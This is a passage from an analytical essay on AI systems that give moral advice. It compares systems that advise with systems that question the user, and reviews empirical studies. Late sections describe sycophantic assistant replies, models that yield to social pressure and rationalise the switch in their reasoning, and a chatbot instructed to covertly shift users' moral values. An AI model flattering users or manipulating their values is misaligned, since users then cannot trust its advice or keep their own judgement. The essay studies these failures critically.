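Deferring about cases is harder to assess. Sliwa acknowledges that her examples of acceptable deference might all seem to be about cases. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that is even closer to what a supportive system does. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. When the women he lives with say that a man is sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Doing so helps him act on a principle he already holds. He may understand why sexism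 is wrong and lack only the ability to spot it.

So the objections weaken as deference moves from principles to facts, and a supportive system avoids the worst of them, but not all, because deciding what a principle requires can amount to deciding what the principle is. If the man who shares his father's care with two sisters accepts a system's advice that fairness means equal hours, he has taken a view of fairness on trust. Sliwa herself doubts that anyone can clearly separate learning to apply a norm from accepting a new one. Even a report that a farm treats its hens well, which sounds factual, contains a moral judgement.

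A system that gives moral advice also has to settle conflicts between principles. O'Neill and colleagues suppose that eating the chicken at her grandmother's house is the best thing Flora can do, given everything she values, but that she eats it only because the system recommends it. The system has ranked her grandmother's feelings above her concern for animals, and Flora has accepted the ranking without knowing the reasons for it. On Nickel's view, her act may not be a moral one. She will also be no better at deciding what to do at the next family dinner.

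Hills reports a reply by the philosopher Julia Markovits that someone who follows good moral advice may be doing the right thing for the right reason. Similarly, a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, even if she couldn't explain how it works. Markovits's view is plausible for the shopkeeper, whose customer gets the correct change whatever he was thinking, but less plausible for Flora, because part of what makes eating the chicken right is that it shows appreciation. If her grandmother learned that Flora had eaten it on her phone's instructions, she might wish that Flora had refused.

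### Telling and showing

Flora might not have needed to defer if the system had reminded her how much trouble her grandmother had taken. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration, in which one person prompts another to see something for herself. For example, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who will believe him because she trusts him, or he can point out of the window. She learns that it is raining either way, but if she looks for herself, her knowledge does not depend on Rahij's reliability.

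O'Neill and colleagues worry that an AI adviser's workings would be too complex for it to give users adequate reasons. Current language models readily give reasons, though these may not be what produced the advice. That is a serious problem for a user who defers to the machine, but less so for one who treats the reasons as suggestions and checks them. In an example from Landes and colleagues, Rahij likes to joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper. He has no idea whether she has, but the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake.

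The wording of advice doesn't determine how a user will take it, since "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an order and a flat statement can start someone thinking. Landes and colleagues argue that supportive systems encourage users to treat them as authorities. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they will readily trust advice based on those values. They may also feel they did their moral thinking when they set the system up, and assume they already know the reasons for its recommendations. If this is right, basing advice on users' own principles makes them more likely to defer to it, although it also makes their deference less objectionable.

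Showing also has limits, because Peter can be shown a sexist remark and still see nothing wrong with it, whereas anyone who looks out of the window can see rain. He could take the women's word for now and ask them to explain afterwards. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential, and a conversation like this might be an example.

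### Who answers for bad advice

A friend who gives someone bad moral advice can share the blame. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why it is acceptable to take another person's word on a moral question. A machine may be unable to share the blame, because nobody can punish it or properly hold it to account.

Suppose Flora's system misapplies her principle about promises. It treats missing her sister's wedding ceremony as half a broken promise and recommends the slow train, without showing her this judgement. Flora arrives in time for the dinner and finds her sister in tears. Flora owes her an apology, because she made the promise, chose the train, and knew her sister well enough to ask herself whether the ceremony mattered. Sliwa describes a woman who asks her mother about every hard decision so that she can blame her mother when it turns out badly. Flora would be doing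 something similar if she told her sister the app was at fault.

Her sister could hardly blame her for relying on the system if it had got a fact wrong, such as an arrival time, and she had no reason to doubt it. But people expect each other to know what their own promises mean. Relying on a machine's advice about how one's principles apply is therefore a poor excuse when the advice is bad, even though it is easier to defend than relying on its advice about the principles themselves.

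The company that made the system may also be at fault. It sold Flora a product for applying her principles, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that the makers of such products build in many value judgements that users can't inspect. If the company knew that its software often misjudged promises, or hid how the software had treated the ceremony, it shares the blame. If the company showed her that judgement clearly and Flora ignored it, most of the blame is hers.

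Sometimes neither may be at fault. The designers might have tested the system carefully, and Flora might have checked everything she reasonably could. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gaps" for cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody is properly to blame. The gap is narrower for an adviser than for a machine that acts by itself, because a person decides whether to follow the advice. Even if she wasn't to blame, Flora would still have to make it up to her sister, as she would if a snowstorm had stopped the train.

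### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that relying on such advice for years could weaken people's moral judgement or keep it from developing, which she calls moral deskilling. As Landes and colleagues present her argument, moral judgement is a skill that people acquire by practising "under the right conditions and with sufficient opportunity for repetition". People need this skill whatever moral theory they hold, since even a committed utilitarian or Kantian has to notice what matters in a situation and interpret it. People who let machines do the noticing and interpreting get less practice at it.

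Losing a skill can be worthwhile if it lets someone gain a more useful one. Someone who forgets how to read a map, for example, may become very good with a phone. Vallor thinks moral skills are different because they are valuable in themselves and help people develop virtue. In this view, people who couldn't be just or compassionate without a machine would be "diminished as creatures", even if the machine never failed.

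This argument applies strongly to supportive systems, even though the objections to deference seemed weaker against them. These systems take over the skill Vallor describes, which is applying principles to cases. Flora could keep all her principles but gradually lose the ability to live by them without help. If she then lost her phone, she might be worse off than before she started using the system.

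But Flora needn't do every part of the work herself. *Who's in Charge?* counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only when people need that skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on that judgment. It gives the example of navigating by the stars, which people with GPS no longer need to know how to do. By that test, Flora loses nothing important if an app compares carbon footprints for her.

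Practice with a machine can also build skill. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs play. Sliwa similarly expects that someone who asks a friend which of her emails sound rude may learn to recognize rudeness herself. A user is probably much more likely to learn if she forms her own view before she sees the advice, because she can then compare the two.

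The closest evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres began using AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The experienced doctors may also have paid less attention when the AI was off, rather than lost a skill in three months.

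Sliwa's comparison with X-rays suggests that moral perception could decline in a similar way. There is reason to expect less deskilling, though, because someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel still makes many moral judgements every day without one, while these doctors repeatedly used AI for the narrow visual task of finding growths. Any decline may also be harder to detect. A hospital can count the adenomas its doctors find, while a person who has become less sensitive to others may miss the change because she would need some of that lost sensitivity to notice it. A direct test would ask people to judge and explain unfamiliar cases without help, before and after several months of using a moral adviser.

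The loss could affect more than the users. Landes and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that those who defer are free-riding on everyone else's. This argument is stronger against deferring to machines than to friends, because different people's friends give different advice, but millions of people may consult the same model. If that model misjudges a common kind of situation, society needs people who can still recognise the mistake.

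### What people say and what they do

People often say they don't want moral advice from machines. Myers and Everett found that people expect AI to reason like a utilitarian, and that utilitarian advice lowers their trust in human advisers too. Even people who agreed with a machine's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human. A supportive system might avoid some of this distrust, since it would give utilitarian advice only to utilitarians.

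People are less wary when they have the advice in front of them. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them in Appiah's style. The 187 people in a pilot study included academics, clergy, business students and members of the public. Without knowing who had written which answer, they rated the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. A further 642 people then considered five dilemmas each, in one of three conditions:

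| What people saw | What they chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI | 27% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 47% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 54% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks once they see how good it is. But the question also changed, as they acknowledge, and someone can find an AI's answer more useful while still preferring to consult a person. The effect of naming the source is clearer, at only about 7 percentage points.

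On four dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. Readers may sometimes want a verdict, which is also the easiest kind of advice to defer to.

Distrust doesn't seem to offer much protection either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months on command exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options for sacrificing soldiers to save civilians or the reverse. The options that killed more civilians led to fewer deaths overall.

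After the cadets had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and almost half changed their answers (49% with the robot and 48% with the human). The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than at the start.

Several cadets expressed doubts about the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot's advice swayed cadets about as often as the human's did. Similarly, the source of the advice made no detectable difference in the experiments on everyday dilemmas. Very few cadets said they were just following the assistant. Most referred to the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duty of soldiers.

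The advice may have brought these reasons to mind, in which case the cadets were not simply deferring, or the cadets may have found them afterwards to justify their answers. The study can't separate these explanations, because it had no group that answered three times without advice and the recommendations always came in the same order. Since the advice was about which principle should guide the choice, the study does suggest that people will change their answers on the kind of question where deference is hardest to defend.

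People may rely on a machine less if they think it has values of its own. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with AI suggestions. Showing them an overview of values attributed to the AI reduced the share of the essay that it wrote by an average of 20%. The essays were about subjects such as their favourite food, so the result may not carry over to moral advice. If it does, that is a problem for supportive systems, because presenting advice as coming from the user's own values may lead people to rely on it more.

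### Handing over the judgement

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 to see how people use chatbots outside experiments. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a stronger model rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

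The study looked for three risks: a conversation might distort what the user believes about the world, replace the user's values with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over actions that ought to express those values. For value judgements, a conversation counted as free of risk if the AI helped the user clarify her own values and offered several perspectives. The risk was mild if she occasionally asked for the AI's opinion but kept her authority to decide. It was moderate if she regularly relied on the AI for verdicts, such as whether she was a good person, and severe if she systematically left moral judgement to it.

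Severe cases of each of the three kinds appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.076%, which would mean about 76,000 conversations a day in a service that handles a hundred million. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

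These figures measure how often harm might happen. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. Users seemed to have acted against their own values in about 0.018% of conversations. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no clear case in which the AI's values had replaced the user's. But they could look only at single conversations, and they may have missed people who had fully adopted the AI's values, because those people would not regret what they had done.

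This scale is an awkward fit for a supportive system. By the study's definition, a value judgement disempowers someone when it isn't authentic to her own values, so a system that correctly applied Flora's principles wouldn't disempower her. But the scale measures how much judgement she hands over, so if she asked for a verdict every day, she could be rated a moderate risk even if every verdict matched her principles. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deference isn't always harmful. If the only worry is whether Flora acts on her own values, the rating would be a false alarm. But she might be losing the ability to apply them.

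Users' ratings are a poor warning sign. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. A company that trained its models on users' immediate reactions could therefore encourage people to hand over more of their judgement. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on prompts they had written to invite such reliance. It neither strongly favoured nor reliably disfavoured answers that took over the user's judgement.

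## Systems that question the user instead of advising

Lara and Deckers designed their questioning system to stop people from handing over their moral judgement. They think supportive systems also encourage this, and they make two criticisms of these systems.

One problem with systems that advise is that the user stays passive. Once Flora has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject each recommendation. She needn't understand how her concern for the climate led the software to recommend the slow train, so if it stopped working, she might decide no better than before she had it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar point from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent by using it. Showing Flora the reasoning might not help much, since Landes and colleagues found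 that advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none.

The other complaint is that the user's values stay fixed. Flora could change her ranking, but Lara and Deckers doubt that she would. People are reluctant to change their values, and probably more so when a machine they consider reliable has just based its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen concede that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection. This complaint is the weaker of the two, because surprising advice can make a user reconsider her principles, as it did for the utilitarian told to give away half her income. But a user whose principles never produce unwelcome advice has no such prompt to reconsider them.

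### Six functions

Lara and Deckers's system starts without a list of values. The user says what she thinks she should do, the system asks questions about it, and she makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers want the system to perform six functions.

The system provides *factual support* by telling the user when the evidence contradicts something her judgement relies on. It improves *conceptual clarity* by pointing out that a word such as "person" or "guilt" has several meanings and asking which one she intends. It checks her *logic* for fallacies and for conflicts between her judgements. It tests *ethical plausibility* by telling her what the main moral theories imply about the issue and warning her when her view is far from common sense or the law.

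The other two functions resemble parts of Savulescu and Maslen's design. The system warns the user when hunger, exhaustion or a noisy room might impair her thinking. It also helps her carry out her decision, much as medical software helps a doctor turn a diagnosis into a treatment.

### "Never lie" and a hidden diagnosis

Suppose Nadia's principle is "never lie". The hospital has told her, but not yet her father, that he has cancer. She tells the system she plans to hide it from him.

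The system starts with *conceptual clarity*, asking, "What do you count as a lie? Would keeping quiet be one?" Nadia says it wouldn't, because a lie is a false statement and she plans to say nothing. The system then tests her *logic* by asking, "What will you say if he asks what the scan showed?" She would tell him it was an ulcer, and she sees that this would be a lie. She says her real rule may be never to lie for her own benefit.

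To check for *factual support*, the system asks, "What makes you think the news would harm him? Has he ever said what he would want?" Nadia is afraid that her father would give up, as her uncle did. Then she remembers how angry he was when doctors kept his mother's illness from him. To test *ethical plausibility*, the system mentions that many people think patients are entitled to know their diagnosis, and asks why he should be an exception. Nadia replies that in her family, children carry bad news for their parents.

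It is past midnight, and she has said she hasn't slept since the scan. The system asks about her *own condition*: "Do you have to decide this tonight?" In the morning she decides to ask her father how much he wants to know, and to answer him truthfully. The system's final question, about *carrying out the decision*, is "Could his doctor be there when you talk to him?"

A supportive system that accepted "never lie" without question would have told Nadia to say nothing to her father, or to tell him the truth if he asked. She would not have discovered that she was unsure of the rule, or that she had been guessing what he wanted.

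### Lara's defence

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) calls the assistant SocrAI and defends it as a way to make people more autonomous. For Lara, an autonomous person has examined her values, identifies with them and has the resolve to act on them. A drug that makes people kinder bypasses this examination, and a supportive system lets the user skip it, because she may enter values she has never thought much about. SocrAI would make her practise examining her values, so that in time she could decide well without it.

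The effort also has value in itself. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* argues that an aid needn't make moral improvement a lesser achievement if the user still improves mainly through her own reflection and response to reasons. People normally admire someone's moral growth because she achieved it this way.

Lara adds another function, cognitive empathy, which is the ability to work out what someone else thinks and feels. Lara leaves out the desire to help so that the system won't push users towards compassion. Virtual reality might let Nadia see the hospital room from her father's bed.

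A human teacher could ask the same questions, but Lara thinks a machine would handle more information, be available at any hour and have fewer biases. In 2021 the main disadvantage was that machines conversed slowly and clumsily, which is no longer true of language models. Lara would also guard against emotional dependence by giving SocrAI no human or animal form and not having it imitate the user's moods. The user could stop at any point to ask where its information came from.

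Being questioned is often unpleasant. In Plato's dialogues, Euthyphro escapes Socrates's questions by saying he is in a hurry. Lara expects people to tolerate questions better from an assistant that has no doctrine to teach, but admits that SocrAI will appeal only to those who agree, at least partly, that an unexamined life is not worth living. Such people may be a minority of chatbot users, since Cheng and colleagues found that people who want help with a moral judgement mostly ask for a verdict.

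### Improving the reasoning instead of the conclusion

Lara's design assumes that people who reason better will usually reach better conclusions. Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, defends a version of this assumption. Direct moral enhancement is meant to give people the beliefs, motives or conduct that the enhancer considers right. Indirect enhancement is meant to make people more likely to get things right, without deciding in advance what is right. Schaefer prefers the indirect kind because people disagree so much about morality. Even on this view, good reasoning may lead some people to bad conclusions.

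In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) adapt John Rawls's 1951 description of a competent judge to list six capacities that should make moral judgement more reliable: logical competence, understanding of concepts, knowledge of facts, openness to changing one's mind, empathy and avoidance of bias. Improving these capacities does not require the enhancer to take a side on moral questions such as abortion.

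Their argument for logic starts from the fact that inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. Suppose a woman thinks that every corrupt politician deserves punishment, that her favourite politician is slightly corrupt, and that this politician doesn't deserve punishment. At least one of these beliefs is false. If she notices the conflict and gives one up, the remaining two could both be true.

But she may give up the wrong belief. In the simplest case, she has two beliefs that contradict each other, one true and one false, and she drops the false one with probability *r*, so the belief she keeps is true with probability *r*. If *r* is 0.5, the questioning has made her consistent, but what she believes on the subject is no more likely to be true than before. If *r* is below 0.5, she would have done better to keep both beliefs.

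Schaefer and Savulescu discuss this problem using Huckleberry Finn. They accept that logic alone might have led Huck to turn Jim in, but they expect the other capacities to help. Better knowledge would have undermined the racist claims behind slavery, and empathy would have shown Huck what Jim stood to suffer. In effect, they think these capacities raise *r*. They also see no reason why people would systematically drop the wrong belief, except through bias, which their programme aims to reduce. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how well the programme reduces bias, because people often have an interest in keeping the belief that requires less sacrifice.

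The enhancer also needs a standard for what counts as bias. Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as giving weight to something irrelevant, which requires a view about what is relevant. They offer a more neutral version, by which people are biased only if they give weight to something they themselves consider irrelevant. Klincewicz's John isn't biased by that standard, because he thinks it matters that the victim is Chinese. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that such committed racists are now relatively rare, and that most racism comes from people who reject it in principle. If so, the neutral version would help many people, though it wouldn't help people like John.

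### Several mentors instead of one Socrates

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels agree with Lara and Deckers that a machine should help people think for themselves, but object that the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". He had his own views, and people learned by arguing with him about them. Volkman and Gabriels doubt that a machine restricted to facts, definitions and logic could show more moral insight than a clever adolescent.

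Volkman and Gabriels propose a set of AI mentors, each trained in one tradition. Developers could add mentors one at a time. A user might talk with a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, and the mentors could also debate each other. Volkman and Gabriels compare the transcript to a book that the user helps to write and has the final say over. The user would make progress as a philosophy student does, by contributing to the conversation with more clarity, depth and sensitivity.

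A Kantian mentor might insist that Nadia may not deceive her father even out of kindness, while a Confucian one might begin with what a daughter owes a sick parent. Each mentor resembles an arguing system, but the set as a whole doesn't push her towards one conclusion, and she hears the best case against each view from a mentor with the opposite one. This is an advantage over Klincewicz's engine, which has no opposing mentor.

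Someone still has to choose the mentors, and a user can spend all her time with the one who agrees with her. Volkman and Gabriels also admit that a "bewildering array" of outlooks may make moral improvement harder. They welcome the difficulty because they think people develop practical wisdom by struggling with such questions. Their mentors would suit someone with a year to think better than someone who must make a decision before her father comes home from hospital on Friday.

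### How neutral are the questions?

The system's questions did much to steer Nadia's conversation towards honesty. It could instead have asked what she owes a frightened old man, whether he would enjoy his last summer more without knowing, and what his brothers would think of her if she told him. These questions are also fair, and they might have led her to keep quiet. A system can't ask every relevant question, so it has to choose, and its choice reflects some view of what matters.

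The demand for consistency also favours some moral outlooks over others. Lara and Deckers give the example of someone who justifies one act because it promotes everyone's happiness and another because it respects persons, whatever its effect on happiness. They want the system to ask for a further criterion that reconciles the two. A utilitarian already has one, but someone who believes, like W. D. Ross, that there are several duties and no master rule would have to keep defending her view, even though it is a respectable one.

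Questioning also favours values that are easy to put into words. Volkman and Gabriels describe an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who had sex once, with consent and contraception. Most people said it was wrong, looked for reasons, and often kept their verdict even when every reason failed. On this account, people in Western, educated societies get little practice in explaining concerns about sanctity, loyalty or authority. The participants' failure to defend their verdict doesn't prove it wrong, though it may be. Someone mainly concerned with preventing harm would find SocrAI's questions much easier to answer.

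The plausibility test has a conservative bias. Lara and Deckers include it because strict logic can lead to foolish conclusions, and they say the system should inform users of the common view without favouring it. But only people who depart from that view get a warning. In Huck's Missouri, the system would have told an abolitionist that her opinion was neither common nor legal, and raised no objection to a slaveholder's. This is awkward for Lara and Deckers, who criticise exhaustive enhancement for leaving no room for dissent.

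Lara replies to the opposite worry, that a neutral system would let people defend any conclusion they liked. Requiring consistency, precision and a basis in fact would rule out many widely accepted moral positions, and Lara thinks moral values must also be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone equal consideration. This gives the design more moral content but makes it less neutral. Nadia, for example, may think her loyalty to her father needs no impersonal justification.

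Lara and Deckers also expect their system to persuade, since they think people will find reason harder to resist when it comes from a reliable machine. The system can persuade without becoming an arguing system, provided it doesn't start with a conclusion. It can be neutral about what Nadia should tell her father and still be built around a particular way of thinking about the question. Designers should tell users about that way of thinking.

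Users can't easily tell whether a system's questions are meant to lead them to a particular conclusion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people gave immorality ratings and then talked with a chatbot. Its instructions were to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher, and the study found that the changes lasted. A designer could give a questioning system the same instructions. Outsiders could guard against this by testing the system with users on opposite sides of an issue and comparing how hard it presses each side.

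### Too little time, or no wish to be questioned

Lara acknowledges that the Socratic method works better for people with enough time, intellectual curiosity and practice in argument. Some people lack these, and others have learned how to live from elders, scripture or the example of someone they admire. A woman who learned this way may think that "my grandmother taught me" is a complete reason. Lara and Deckers's system would ask, "Is this your last reason?" If she has no other, she may find the question rude or feel that she has lost an argument she never wanted.

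She might get more from questions that fit her tradition, such as what her grandmother would have done in this situation. A mentor of the kind Volkman and Gabriels propose could ask them. But such questions may never lead her to examine the tradition itself, which matters far more when following it means disowning her son than when it means keeping a holiday in a certain way.

Even an enthusiastic user may not have time to be questioned. If Nadia's father wakes up and asks what the scan showed, she has a few seconds to answer. A supportive system could have given her a rule or a reminder beforehand, but a questioning system can't examine her reasons while he waits. She could prepare by talking through likely situations and making if-then plans for them. In an emergency she hasn't foreseen, the system helps only if earlier practice has improved her unaided judgement.

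### Scores for the machine's replies

Simple questioning programs existed long before language models. Lara and Deckers describe one about Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. The program repeatedly asked users whether to grant his wish, then showed them interviews and other material that might change their minds. SocrAI remained an idea. According to a Nautilus interview published after ChatGPT became famous, nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara. IPT's *Mesotis*, a plan for coaching citizens through Socratic dialogue, is also a conceptual model.

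Anyone can now tell a language model to behave like Socrates. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) gave five leading models four personas. The Socratic persona asked probing questions and refused to give direct answers. A "guardian angel" offered comfort, and a rational counsellor analysed costs, benefits and principles. A "virtue exemplar" was told to combine the strengths of the other three.

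Each model received three standard messages about each of six situations, such as a friend's confession to a crime or an employee's discovery of fraud. This produced 360 replies. Raters scored them from 1 to 7 on support for the user's autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and relationship building. Wu and colleagues then multiplied each persona's average by a "balance" score. Because of how they defined balance, this is the same as subtracting the spread of the six scores from their average:

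final score = average × (1 − spread ÷ average) = average − spread

| Persona | Average | Spread | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.95 | 1.35 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 1.05 | 4.86 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.90 | 3.13 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.28 | 5.36 |

The Socratic persona had the highest average but came third after the deduction for uneven scores, mainly because it responded poorly to emotion. Wu and colleagues conclude that the virtue exemplar is the best default, that Socratic questioning suits users who ask to explore their values, and that it should not be used when someone may be at risk of self-harm. The last recommendation is sensible regardless of the scores. The ranking is less secure, because a user who wants to think hard about a decision may not need the same system to provide comfort, so unevenness is not always a fault. The virtue exemplar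 was also instructed to show the same balance that raises the final score.

No real users took part, so the scores measure how well the models played their roles. The scoring guide even gave Socratic questioning as an example of the best help with thinking. Two raters scored about a fifth of the conversations together, and the principal researcher scored the rest alone. The labels were hidden, but the Socratic conversations were probably easy to recognise.

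### Effects on people

Not every chatbot that teaches ethics questions its users. Chauhan and Dutt (2026), in *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement*, tested a chatbot that answered prepared questions about the Bhagavad Gita, which users typed in. A Socratic chatbot would have asked the questions instead. The study randomly assigned 60 people to spend seven minutes using the chatbot, reading the same material on paper, or sitting quietly. On a quiz afterwards, the chatbot and reading groups both showed a better understanding of the text than the group that sat quietly. The quiz did not test how well participants judged moral cases.

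*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring moral skill. Groups discussed the ethics of technology design with language-model agents, and the participants' ethical sensitivity rose. They improved more at noticing ethical issues than at reasoning about the consequences of a decision. They credited much of the improvement to stages where they identified the people a product would affect and wrote reviews of the product. Those exercises are closer to Lara's cognitive empathy than to checking an argument for contradictions.

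The largest test of Socratic dialogue is about politics. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants. In the first, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their position on mental health and gun regulation. People with extreme positions became more moderate than those who wrote reflectively alone, used an AI to manage their emotions or had an AI correct their grammar. The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate, and they also gave more to causes on the other side and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

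The transcripts suggest that the change came from people giving more consideration to other perspectives. The quality of their arguments did not account for it, although Lara and Deckers would have expected those arguments to improve. The effect was concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their views, were easily swayed by political leaders, or rarely talked with the other side. After a month it had lasted only in some respects, and it barely spread to issues that people hadn't discussed.

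Moderation helps people compromise, but it isn't the same as better moral judgement. Abolitionists' views, for example, were extreme by the standards of their time. Asking people to defend their own views also moved them in a predictable direction, which is evidence against the claim that the questioning is neutral. Participants who were questioned felt as much in control of their opinions as those who only had their grammar corrected. They may have been right, because nobody gave them a conclusion to accept. But people steered by biased questions might feel equally in control, so the feeling can't show whether a system has left the decision to its user.

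## Whether language models keep to the user's principles

Feelings are also a poor guide to whether a supportive system is working, because advice can seem to follow from a user's principles when it doesn't. Suppose Martin has told his assistant that he doesn't fly to places he can reach by train. He has a meeting in another city next week. Taking the train would mean a night in a hotel, while flying would get him home the same evening. He writes that he is worn out and asks whether it would be all right to fly just this once.

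One bad reply would be "Of course. You've had a hard month, and one flight won't hurt." This reply shows sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's considered standards. Another bad reply would be "Yes. One person's flights hardly affect the climate, and an evening with your family matters more." This reply replaces Martin's ranking of the climate and his home life with one from the model's training or from the company that built the app.

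Both replies recommend that Martin fly, so the recommendation alone doesn't show which fault produced it. If Martin had written that he loves long train journeys, the sycophantic assistant would recommend the train, while the one that puts family evenings first would still recommend the flight. An assistant may openly disagree with Martin's rule without committing either fault, provided it tells him what the rule implies.

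### Pressure from experts and majorities

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured how readily nine models change their answers under social pressure. The models answered factual and moral questions, each with two possible answers, then answered again after reading that experts, or most people, favoured one of the two. The remark gave no reasons, and it sometimes favoured the answer that the question set counted as right and sometimes the other one. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection that covers commonsense morality, duty, justice and virtue.

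Kim and Flanigan calculated how often a misleading remark made a model abandon a right answer (harmful compliance) and how often a helpful remark made it correct a wrong one (beneficial compliance). Then

compliance asymmetry = beneficial compliance rate ÷ harmful compliance rate

A model that changes its answer mainly when it should scores well above 1, and one that gives way in both directions equally scores 1. These are the averages across the nine models when the remarks were strongly worded:

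| Questions | Harmful compliance | Beneficial compliance | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

The last column shows the average of the nine models' individual ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the two averages beside it. Models with more factual knowledge were more selective on factual questions but not on moral ones.

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure, the models gave the "right" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, it can't distinguish a remark that points towards the label from one that points away, so we should expect an asymmetry near 1.

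The models' low scores probably understate their moral knowledge. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and compared the lists with ones written by philosophers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored at chance on Kim and Flanigan's moral questions, covered 86% of the philosophers' points. Three much stronger models covered 84% to 89%. A model can write a long list that includes most of the right considerations without weighing them well, but the result suggests that the low scores were partly due to the ETHICS questions or their two-answer format.

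For a supportive system, how often it switches its answer matters more than which way it switches. If Martin's rule settles the case, learning that most people would fly is no reason to change the advice, whichever answer is marked right in a question set. Every such switch is a failure unless his principles tell him to defer to other people. The models switched about 37% of the time when a strong remark opposed their first answer to a moral question.

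One of the remedies also looks better by this standard. When Kim and Flanigan told the models to judge independently of what others think, harmful compliance on moral questions fell to 16% and beneficial compliance to 17%. Martin would want both figures to fall, though Kim and Flanigan regard the result as a failure to restore selectivity. Asking the models to reason before answering raised both figures to about 51%. In 82% of the moral cases that Kim and Flanigan examined, the pressure had distorted the reasoning itself, so a user who read it would have found an argument for the new answer instead of a sign that something had gone wrong.

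These rates may not hold for current assistants, because newer models have replaced all nine, which included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The tendency to agree has not disappeared, though. ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed most people's plans for splitting the £97 prize, although some of those plans may have deserved it.

### What a user's job suggests

A user can shift a model's moral judgement without pressing it or expressing any opinion. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each conversation, the user sent four neutral messages about work in one of twenty professions, such as judge, debt collector or community organiser, and then asked how wrong an act was, from 0 to 100. The ten acts came from the philosopher Bernard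 Gert's list of common moral rules, which include rules against killing, deceiving, cheating and breaking the law.

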